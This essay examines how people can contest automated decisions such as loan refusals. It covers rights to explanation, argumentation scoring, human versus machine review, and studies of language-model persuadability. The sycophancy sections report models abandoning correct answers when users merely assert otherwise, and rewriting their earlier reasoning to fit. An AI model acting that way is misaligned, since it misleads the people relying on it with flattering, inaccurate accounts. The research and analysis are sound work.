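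One reason to limit the number of queries is that people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Logistic regression, a simple model that lenders often use, has only 21 unknown numbers when it uses 20 numerical features, so 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to reconstruct it. A limit of five queries per person would not prevent this if five applicants shared their results. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less per query, but would also hide how close an applicant had come to approval.

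The other is gaming, which means changing something to improve a score without becoming more likely to repay. An applicant might learn that moving a debt into a relative's name would get her the loan. Huang and Grote warn that gaming is easier for people who are already privileged, so it could increase inequality.

Gaming is a more serious objection to queries about future applications than to queries about past decisions. If the loan applicant finds that removing a debt would raise her score to 0.64, she still has to prove that the debt was already settled when the lender refused her, and she can't do that by rearranging her finances afterwards. A lender could therefore let her test corrections to her record more freely than changes she might make later, as long as it checks the evidence before acting on the result.

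### Is there a right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether people are morally entitled to an explanation, whatever the law requires. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases such a right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning their ability to tell institutions what matters to them, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most when people can't realistically avoid the institutions that have power over them. Vredenburgh argues that a right exists if it is necessary to protect an important interest from a widespread threat, and if everyone could reasonably accept the burden it imposes.

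Her main example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, but had received no negative feedback about his behaviour at work since his diagnosis. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles employment discrimination.

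Behm had only a piece of evidence, and Vredenburgh argues that most people in his position could not have used it. They would not have known why employers thought the test was relevant, so they could not have judged whether it was. She concludes that people need an explanation of the rules and the main reasons for them. But Behm's father made a complaint without such an explanation, which suggests that expert help matters at least as much.

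Vredenburgh wants people to have free experts and advocates. She raises the worry that an accurate explanation may be too complicated to use, that a simple one may leave out what matters, and that tailoring one to each person could cost too much. She would therefore require only a general description of the rules, with experts to help people apply it. When campaigners publicised how Australia's robo-debt system averaged incomes, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of how the system had handled their own cases. The loan applicant would need more than a general description, because the rule about open debts is reasonable and the mistake is in her file.

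Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. In her view, an explanation must at least identify what made a difference to the decision, which may be impossible for complex systems. People often also want to know why it made a difference. A lender might count a long loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with being rich, and the second reason seems less fair. But software doesn't have reasons, and she compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. She adds that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers.

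The first of these objections is weaker for a single decision than for a whole model. However complex the model is, a lender can rerun it without the debt to see whether the debt made a difference. The lender also has reasons even if its software doesn't, because someone decided to include loan history or to keep using a model that relies on it. Taylor accepts that software may reflect an organisation's reasons, but notes that organisations usually keep these secret. That seems to support requiring disclosure, since a company can choose to be less secretive. Her point about cost is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how much detail the right would require.

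Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. This could reveal patterns no individual applicant would notice. But a lender whose overall results were accurate and fair could still record one person's debt incorrectly, and correcting the error would hardly change its statistics. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well judging outcomes would serve the goals explanations were meant to serve.

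In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that for most decisions an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people need. They also see no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than in similar areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation.

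How rare serious errors are is an empirical question, but explanations may be worth requiring even if they are rare. Most criminal convictions may be correct, but few people would abolish appeals for that reason. The comparison with appeals holds only if explanations catch serious errors that cheaper measures would miss. Letting people see their files is a cheaper way to catch a false entry, and probably a better one.

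According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that ordinary people can't be expected to have the statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret these explanations correctly. Grote and Paulo would prefer independent institutions to check models for safety, much as regulators check medicines. Counterfactuals are easier to understand than other methods, since children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have happened. But Yaojun also had to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to use his. Huang and Grote object that leaving everything to independent institutions would take away people's ability to act for themselves, so they propose case workers instead.

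A lender could give the loan applicant much of what she needs without settling this dispute. It could show her the file, let her test the corrected entry, and accept the job contract as evidence, all without explaining how the model works. An explanation would help her more if every entry were accurate and she had to work out which fact about her life might change the decision.

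## Can an automated explainer be argued with, and when should it give way?

A lender's chat assistant may apologise to a loan applicant for an error in her file but have no power to change the refusal. This could leave her worse off than if it had declined to discuss the error, because she might think the apology means the decision has been corrected and miss the deadline for a formal appeal. An explainer like this should tell her in the same message that the refusal still stands, and should forward her proof of the error to someone who can change the decision.

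An automated explainer's account of why a loan was refused may also be wrong. Some explainers only put into words the figures the lender computed from the scoring model, such as how much each debt lowered the score. A lender could instead give a language model the applicant's file and the result, and have it write a plausible reason. That reason will probably read better, but it may have had nothing to do with the score.

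Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary traveller called David, whose AI assistant recommends a destination. When he asks why, it mentions that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He told it both things, but he can't know whether they affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. David loses little if the reason is invented, but the loan applicant could spend a week collecting payslips to answer a point about her income when it was the open debt that had lowered her score.

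The lender can check for this by changing the feature that the explainer named and rerunning the model. Asking the language model to write out its reasoning is a weaker check. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites evidence that such reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer.

### What should change its answer?

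People expect a judge to be open to persuasion, but only up to a point. Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge can't give a fair hearing if she has made up her mind before hearing both sides, and isn't really deciding if she always agrees with the best advocate or the latest argument.

An automated explainer should meet the same standard. It should change its answer when the applicant gives it a relevant new fact, such as the creditor's letter, or a sound reason, but not because she repeats herself, writes well or has the last word.

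A lender could test for this before putting an explainer on its website. It would give the explainer the same evidence in plain and polished prose, once and five times, and before and after the lender's reasons for the refusal. The answer should be the same every time. The lender would then remove the evidence and check that the answer changes, because an explainer that never changes its answer would also pass the first part of the test.

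### Software built to receive objections

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed Algocate, a system for challenging decisions, and tried it on credit decisions. The person states why the decision should have been different, and the software looks for evidence about whether the decision meets a norm that is independent of the model, such as a written rule or the lender's objectives. The model's own score would therefore not count as a defence of the decision.

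Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) add in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that people will find automated decisions acceptable only if the decisions seem justified to those who receive them. Seeming justified may be necessary, but it can't be enough, because a persuasive explainer could satisfy someone whose file contains errors.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) says a contestable system needs four things: explanations, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a means of redress. It criticises most explanation methods for producing one answer and allowing no follow-up. In its example, a lender refuses anyone who isn't continuously employed, and its rules count an applicant as continuously employed only if she has a job and has taken no career breaks. An applicant who took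 parental leave might learn from a list of influential features that career breaks counted against her. If she could see the rules, she could object that they penalise parents, and the lender could add an exception.

Leofante and colleagues think computational argumentation is the best foundation for such systems. This branch of AI represents information as arguments that attack or support one another, and uses a fixed procedure to decide which conclusions to accept. An objection becomes one more argument, so the same structure can hold the explanation, the objection and the correction. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly solved these problems separately and that combining the solutions will take considerable engineering.

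### Working through an objection

One widely used procedure is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Every argument starts with a base strength between 0 and 1. If several arguments attack the same claim, DF-QuAD combines their strengths into one number:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

It combines the supporting arguments into a number *s* in the same way. A single attack or support keeps its own strength. If the claim's base strength is *b*, its final strength is:

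- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attacks are stronger
- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the supports are at least as strong

For example, the claim "she will repay" might have a base strength of 0.5. The argument "she has an open debt" attacks it with a strength of 0.8, and "she has a steady income" supports it with a strength of 0.4. The attack is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

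The applicant now replies "the debt is settled, receipt attached", a rebuttal with a strength of 0.9. It attacks the argument about the debt, reducing that argument's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The support is now stronger than the attack by 0.32, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66.

This 0.66 measures how well the claim stands up to the arguments. It is not a 66% chance that she will repay, so the lender can't compare it directly with its threshold of 0.60.

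*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) combines DF-QuAD with language models. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength. The formula then calculates a score for the claim, which is accepted or rejected using a cut-off of 0.5. On three sets of factual claims, this worked about as well as asking a model directly or having it reason step by step. The main benefit is that anyone can change an argument or a strength and calculate the effect on the result, which is not guaranteed when they type an objection into an ordinary chatbot.

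### Who sets the strengths?

The applicant succeeded because the receipt had a strength of 0.9. If its strength were 0.3, the argument about the debt would fall only to 0.56 and the claim would reach 0.42, below the cut-off. She needs the receipt's strength to be above 0.5, so she and the lender could end up arguing about how strong it is.

Freedman and colleagues use a language model to rate each argument's strength. They admit that these ratings are quite subjective and that people would probably disagree about them too. The structure shows exactly how 0.9 leads to 0.66, but not why the receipt deserved 0.9. And if the lender's real decision came from a separate scoring model, the structure doesn't explain that decision.

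Repeating an argument can also raise a claim's score under the formula. Suppose the applicant never mentions the receipt, but makes the point about her income in four different ways, and the software treats these as four arguments of strength 0.4. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. That is more than the 0.8 against her, so the claim rises from 0.3 to about 0.54 and passes the cut-off, even though she has given the lender no new information. Someone has to judge from their meaning that the four arguments are really one, because DF-QuAD has no step for this.

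The choice of formula can also change the decision. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compares language models' judgements of debates with the results of an older rule called QuAD. When a claim has both attacks and supports, QuAD calculates the effect of each side separately and averages the two. With the same arguments and base strengths, QuAD gives the loan claim a strength of 0.40 before the receipt and 0.58 after it, compared with 0.30 and 0.66 under DF-QuAD. If the lender required 0.60, the receipt would be enough under DF-QuAD but not under QuAD.

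Another odd property of QuAD is that an argument with no strength can still weaken a claim. If the lender withdrew the argument about the debt, the claim's strength would rise to 0.70, but if the argument stayed in the structure with zero strength, the claim would rise only to 0.60. DF-QuAD gives 0.70 in both cases, which seems right, since a worthless objection shouldn't count against anyone.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of this to the organisation and the context. It describes a formal dialogue in which the person and the organisation's representative take turns. For example, the representative might argue that an applicant can't have a youth loan because he is over 18, and the applicant might reply that he qualifies because he is under 25 and unemployed. Bare assertions are the weakest arguments, and facts taken from the system's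 inputs are generally the strongest. The dialogue ends when one side can't produce a strong enough reply.

That gives a clear rule for when to give way, but it creates two difficulties for the loan applicant. The entry about her open debt would start as one of the strongest arguments even though it is wrong, and she could dispute it as a factual error only if she knew how. She could also lose because she failed to think of a good reply, even if one existed. The organisation would decide in advance which kinds of argument and evidence to allow, though Dignum and colleagues suggest that people could contest that list too. A lender could make the ranking less arbitrary by basing it on sources the lender can check, so that a creditor's confirmation always outranks an older entry in the file.

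Consistency is easier if everyone's case uses the same arguments. Dejl and colleagues built ArgEval, which uses a language model to turn policy documents into general arguments for and against each option. They tested it on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval selects the arguments that apply to each patient, and correcting an argument affects every later case to which it applies. If a lender used something similar, the next applicant with a receipt would get the same 0.9. A mistaken concession would spread in the same way, so the lender shouldn't let one person's chat alter the shared arguments until someone has checked the change.

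### How little it takes to change a language model's answer

Most chat assistants have no such structure. They respond to objections in ordinary conversation, where language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured this in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and the first was right about half the time. They then challenged the first model with the second model's answer, sometimes with full reasoning and sometimes with almost none. In a separate test, the first model saw both answers side by side and judged which was better, with no user objecting.

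| Challenge | Adopted the other answer | When its first answer was right | When its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone, in a formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| The answer with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be…" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

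A bare assertion worked better than a full argument, and far better than the formal request, which also gave no reasons. The models may have read "the answer should be C" as a correction from someone who knew the answer, whereas the formal request asked them to weigh the suggestion against their earlier analysis. A refused applicant who writes "my application should be approved" is in no position to correct the software, but it might respond to her wording in the same way. These figures might surprise people who prefer human reviewers because they think humans are easier to influence, though Kim and Khashabi didn't test any humans.

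Models adopted the other answer more often when a separate model judged its reasoning to be better, and they were always less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. But being told "The answer should be…" still led them to abandon three-quarters of their right answers. Kim and Khashabi also noticed that the models seldom apologised when they changed an answer, and that they distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer. An explainer that gives way could therefore leave the applicant with a false account of the original decision.

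Comparing the answers side by side gave the largest net gain in accuracy, but that gain depends on how many first answers were wrong. Suppose 100 applicants contest their refusals and only 10 of the refusals are mistaken. At the rates in the table, a side-by-side comparison would correct about 6 mistakes and wrongly reverse about 28 sound decisions. If the applicants just told the model in conversation what the outcome should be, it would correct 9 mistakes and wrongly reverse 68 sound decisions. These rates come from exam-style questions, so they don't predict what would happen with loans, but they suggest that a language model shouldn't reverse a decision because of an argument without checking the evidence.

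### Persuading a model in legal disputes

Suttle and Lillis tested newer models on questions with no agreed answer. They took 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates and some using others, then acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument for each side. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the judge had been influenced only by the merits of the case.

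In smaller follow-up tests, they reversed the order of the arguments and, separately, gave each judge only an argument against its first answer. One version of this second test presented the argument as a user's reply to the model's earlier answer, much as in a chat with an explainer. The other version left out the earlier answer.

| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Result changed when the order changed | Changed its answer, earlier answer absent | Changed its answer in conversation |
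|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without extended reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The quality of the advocate affected every judge. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a better advocate may make better legal points. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, so content mattered somewhat. But the judges also responded to things that human experts didn't value as much. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human opinion is an unreliable standard here too.

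The order of the arguments should never affect a judge's answer, but it clearly affected some judges. The evidence that it affected Gemini is weaker. When Gemini received no arguments, it gave its more common answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to about 15% of cases. Some or all of the 11% of cases in which its answer changed with the order could therefore be due to randomness.

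A low win rate for the strongest advocate doesn't always mean that the judge has a settled view. By that measure, GPT-5 nano was the hardest judge to persuade, yet its decision changed more than half the time when the arguments swapped places. It seems to have been bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

The last column is the most relevant to an automated explainer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer five times as often when the argument came as a reply in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini changed their answers in only about a tenth of such conversations. So language models don't inevitably give in to users, but a lender would have to test the model it planned to use, in the same setting in which applicants would use it. The most capable of these models date from late 2025, and newer ones could behave differently.

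### Does talking to an explainer improve decisions?

An explainer could also be too persuasive. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people each judge ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. Participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Some received no explanation. Others used a dashboard of explanations, one of two chatbots with fixed menus, or a chatbot based on GPT-4 that answered questions people asked in their own words. One of the menu chatbots also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own.

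| Explanation | Accuracy | Final agreement with the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot with prompts to compare reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The menu chatbot without prompts helped people adopt the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong, but people with any kind of explanation were also more likely to give up right answers. GPT-4 chatbot users were significantly more likely to do this than dashboard users, and they had the poorest grasp of which features influenced the AI's advice. They also spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 34 for dashboard users.

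The effect on trust was smaller than the effect on agreement. People who used the dashboard or a menu chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people with no explanation did, but they didn't rate it as significantly more reliable. The chatbots didn't increase trust any more than the dashboard did. He and colleagues suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The last column of the table calls for some caution because the AI was wrong about only three applications, so each person had at most three chances to resist it.

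These participants were playing the lender. Someone who has just been refused a loan has a strong motive to look for mistakes and may be harder to convince. She also knows her own finances, which the participants had to learn from a form. But if the effect also holds for refused applicants, a fluent explainer would lead some of them to drop good objections. Researchers could test this by giving an explainer to people whose files contain a known error and counting how many still appeal.

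### When should it give way?

How readily an explainer should give way depends on what a loan applicant wants it to concede. If she disputes the explanation, the lender can rerun the model and correct the explanation if it was wrong. If she disputes the record, the explainer should accept her correction once the creditor confirms it, even if she argues her case badly. If she wants a review, she should only have to show a serious possibility of error, which is the lower standard that Huang and Grote propose. An unnecessary review takes up some of a reviewer's time, but if the lender wrongly approves a loan, it could lose the money it lent.

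An objection like the one about her job contract is harder to resolve, because nobody can settle it by checking a record. Kim and Khashabi recommend putting such disagreements to a language model in a new session, as a comparison between two positions. A lender could do this with a plain summary of the applicant's evidence, then repeat it with the positions in reverse order. If the two results differed, the case should go to a reviewer with authority to decide it. People who argue well would still have some advantage, because they are also more likely to mention the right facts, but being insistent would help less.

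Even an explainer with no power over the decision could help many people to object. They could use it at midnight, and ask the same question four times without anyone getting impatient. It could ask the applicant whether each debt in her file is still open, and so find the error before she knew there was one. People who can't afford an adviser, or who dread telephoning a bank, have the most to gain. There may be moral reasons for having a person listen, but a human who answers the telephone for two hours a day is little use to someone who works during those hours.

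The same people have the most to lose if the explainer rewards skilful argument. Applicants can already ask a language model to write their objections, which should help those who struggle to write. But in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, where all the advocates were language models, the best still beat the worst most of the time. If lenders let such arguments decide cases, an applicant with an old, free assistant could be refused a loan that someone with the same finances and a better assistant would get.

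A lender might respond by letting nothing an applicant writes have any effect. That would treat everyone alike, but a person whose file is wrong would gain nothing from the conversation, and a printed notice with an address for appeals would take less of her time.

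## Why should a person review the decision and not another machine?

The lender could have a second program review the loan applicant's objection. It could give the program her file, the creditor's letter and the power to reverse the refusal, and keep it separate from the chat assistant so that it isn't influenced by the assistant's earlier answer. The program could then act on her evidence, and it isn't obvious what a human reviewer would add.

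Some arguments for human involvement would require an employee to take part in every decision. Others would only let people who object ask for a human reviewer, or would leave even the review to software as long as a person is responsible for how the system works. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the jobs a human might do, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and being accountable. It also warns policymakers against carelessly adding a human to a system. For example, an employee with four minutes per case can take the blame for a decision but can do little to protect the dignity of the person affected.

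### Dignity and recognition

People who face a serious decision arguably deserve to be recognised as people who can give and understand reasons. If only another person can recognise them in this way, a lender that lets software both refuse a loan applicant and reject her objection treats her as an object to sort. Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane. A loan refusal is far less serious, but the complaint is again that a person is treated as an object.

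Aziz Huq (2020), an American law professor, cites that judgment in *A Right to a Human Decision*, but he doubts that dignity favours human decisions. The word is vague, since a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five uses of it. More importantly, he thinks a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's. In welfare offices and criminal courts, an official may rank people in a hurry, discuss their failings in public, or dislike them. He mentions that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might also prefer dealing with software.

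A defender of the argument can fairly say that a contemptuous official's failure to give people recognition doesn't show that software succeeds. It's less clear that recognition has to come from an individual. A lender whose software can act on the creditor's letter arguably takes the applicant more seriously than one that offers a kind clerk with no power. But software can't offer the understanding of someone who has also been short of money. Some people would value that a great deal, while others are ashamed of their debts and would rather nobody saw them. Dignity therefore supports human review on request, but not in every decision, because some people don't want a person to see their case.

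In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons distinguish this kind of dignity from the dignity of judicial office and ask how AI affects the second. That question matters for courts, but less for a lender's complaints department, which has little dignity of office.

### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgement without relying on humans being good at it. They accept that people can catch some errors that machines miss, but expect this advantage to shrink. They argue from democratic equality that people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, so that judge and judged could always change places. A juror who knows that she could one day be the defendant judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god". Software can't judge in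 that spirit because it can't go to prison, so they would accept robot jurors only once the legal system has robot defendants.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that swapping places is valuable only for what it achieves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the point is to make judges careful with other people's liberty, a legislature could require an AI judge to have a very high threshold for convicting. On this view, the need for role-reversibility in human judges may not extend to AI judges.

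Role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Software could give shorter sentences to everyone over 70, but that would be a lenient rule, whereas mercy usually means choosing not to impose a punishment the rules allow. Huq objects that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But a defendant could have a right to a judge capable of mercy without having a right to receive it.

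For criminal verdicts, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, the argument supports involving a human in every decision. It barely applies to the loan applicant. The bank's reviewer has probably applied for a loan, so the roles are loosely reversible, but the applicant wants the lender to record that she paid, not to show her mercy.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Software can print reasons for a decision, but nobody can reprimand it, and it loses nothing by being wrong. In *The Death of Law*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) borrow the philosopher John Gardner's term "basic responsibility" for the ability to give an intelligible account of what one did. If anyone who imposes a serious decision must have this ability, and must take the blame when the account is a bad one, then software can't make such decisions alone. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review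 of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's article raises the related worry that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability.

The applicant can still blame the lender, which chose the model and set the threshold, even if no employee ever saw her file. Adding a reviewer could shift the blame to the wrong person. If the lender gives the reviewer 200 objections a day and she misses the settled debt, her manager can blame her for a failure that he made almost inevitable.

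Answering for a decision also means explaining it, and the bank's chief executive can apologise for the refusal without knowing why the job contract wasn't enough. The organisation can explain a decision based on a record or a fixed rule by producing the record and the rule, but when a decision depends on judgement, somebody should be able to say how they assessed the evidence. So answerability always requires people to be responsible for the system, and it supports human review on request in cases that depend on judgement. It gives little support for involving a human in every decision, because someone who signs 200 refusals a day can't explain most of them.

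### Judgement and the rule of law

Endicott and Yeung's own argument is about the state. They hold that a community has responsible government only if its officials and institutions can take reasoned action on its behalf, which includes settling legal disputes. To show why software can't do this, they imagine a senior tribunal with a backlog of small, simple cases. It could hand these to newly qualified solicitors, who would hear both sides and write reasoned judgments. Or it could commission software that learns from the tribunal's past decisions and predicts how it would decide each new case.

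Endicott and Yeung think that only the solicitors uphold the rule of law, even if the software's predictions are perfect and the solicitors sometimes reach results that the senior tribunal would not. The solicitors hear arguments and assess them against the law, while the software matches patterns and produces "simulations of judgment". *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) similarly argues that even accurate AI predictions lack the rationales a valid judicial decision needs.

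Endicott and Yeung accept some automated decisions by the state. They think a machine could justly assess driving tests, for instance, but not decide who is competent to vote. They also admit that human tribunals are sometimes arbitrary, but say this is worth accepting. In a footnote, they assume that nobody can appeal from the software's decision, and they allow that a scheme with a right of appeal might be compatible with the rule of law. For decisions that agencies make in bulk, then, their argument mainly supports human review on request.

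The argument also works best against software that only predicts. A language model that reads both sides' arguments, applies the rule and writes reasons looks much more like the junior solicitors. Endicott and Yeung could answer that its written reasons may have had nothing to do with its decision, but people also decide first and find reasons afterwards. The remaining difference is that a solicitor has to answer for a bad judgment, so the argument again depends on answerability. And because the argument is about governments, it doesn't settle who should review a bank's loan decision, though it does bear on any court that later hears the applicant's case.

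Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats power as legitimate if the people subject to it widely accept that its holders exercise it rightfully. Good performance doesn't guarantee that acceptance. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet many still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. One of Abiri's conditions for legitimacy is a "credible second look", meaning accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. This supports review on request, but it supports a human reviewer only as long as people don't find a machine's second look credible. The homeowners who told interviewers that they wanted a human to hear their objections probably wouldn't find it credible yet.

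### Facts the system has no place for

The lender's model has no input for a job contract, but a person can read the contract and see why it matters. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* is sceptical of a right to a human appeal, but acknowledges that people can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process cannot.

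That is true of a credit-scoring model, but much less so of a language model that can read the contract. People may still be better at noticing what is missing from the submitted information. A reviewer might realise that the applicant misunderstood a question on the form. But people also miss things, and Solove and Matsumi themselves say that humans often perform badly when reviewing algorithmic output.

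The argument supports human review on request and not a human in every decision, because the missing fact usually arrives with the objection.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq asks whether anything can justify a general right to a human decision. He considers only decisions in which the state gives people benefits or coerces them, and he assumes that it makes many such decisions and has enough past data to predict well, as with welfare and bail. People choose the data, features and goals of every such system, so every automated decision already involves humans. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement after the machine has classified someone, which in practice is human review.

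Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The check was wrong, but that came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq doesn't deny that this was a good thing, but he asks what would happen if everyone in her position had a right to human review.

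Huq thinks review could easily make things worse, since reviewers would miss some errors and add others. They would also hear from people whom the system had classified correctly, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. If these people tell stories as good as those of people who were misclassified, some of them will win, and a benefit will go to someone who doesn't qualify or a court will release someone dangerous. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

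His main example is American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which he calls a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities increased too.

Huq finds the other grounds for the right no better:

- Accuracy: at tasks that both can do, he thinks machines generally make fewer errors than people.
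- Reasons: public bodies often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a system's designers have already built their reasons into it.
- Individual treatment: good human judgement relies on generalisations too, as Schauer also argued.
- Power: individuals who exercise a right one at a time won't do much to restrain a state or a large company.
- Missing information: if the system leaves out something relevant, the lasting remedy is to add it for everyone.

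In place of the right, Huq proposes limits on where the state may use machines and a standard for how well they must work. Machines shouldn't decide when there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, or when the decision calls for moral judgement. Elsewhere, people should have a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq calls the idea tentative and says more work is needed to determine what this requires.

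The sentencing example is weaker evidence against human review than it looks. Judges used their new discretion in every case, whether or not the defendant had pointed to a mistake. The rise in disparities is therefore a reason for caution about involving a human in every decision, but it is less relevant to reviewers who act only when someone objects and brings new evidence.

The problem of the Elizabeths also depends on the evidence people offer. A reviewer will struggle to tell honest hardship stories from dishonest ones, but an applicant who lies about having settled a debt will find it hard to get the creditor to confirm it.

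Huq's replacement would do little for someone like Catherine Taylor if the system that flagged her was a good one. He accepts this, saying that an error alone doesn't establish a wrong and that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt knowing that some of those convicted will be innocent. But tolerating errors that nobody can identify is different from ignoring one that somebody has found. Even an excellent lending system will hold a few false records, and the loan applicant has a letter proving that hers is false.

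She needs a review, but not necessarily by a human, because a program could check the letter with the creditor. Huq's scepticism holds up well on the narrower question of whether the reviewer must be human.

### The case for a machine reviewer

A lender can test a program for prejudice in ways it can't test a loan officer, for example by giving it the same objection in two accents or under two names. A human reviewer's prejudices are spread over hundreds of separate conversations and are much harder to find. Huq argues that an organisation can correct a program's bias centrally but can't quickly improve thousands of officials. Central control is also a danger, because one biased program affects everyone until someone notices. A machine reviewer that learned from the lender's past decisions might also repeat the mistake under review, so it should have different data and preferably a different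 maker.

Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes.

Human attention is also scarce. Suppose a lender receives 800 objections a month and has 200 hours of reviewers' time, which allows 15 minutes for each. If software could settle the 600 that only require checking a record, reviewers could spend an hour on each of the other 200. Otherwise, the lender may ration human review in worse ways. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites escape automated treatment. In content moderation, for example, a select few get human review, while software makes bulk guesses for everyone else.

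*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects this kind of reasoning when basic rights are at stake, arguing that no one should induce vulnerable people to give up such rights because a theory predicts they would be better off. This is a good reason to be suspicious of consent to machine review in place of human review. If the software answers in a minute and the human reviewer in six months, an applicant who needs the money for rent isn't really choosing. The argument has less force against machine review offered in addition to human review.

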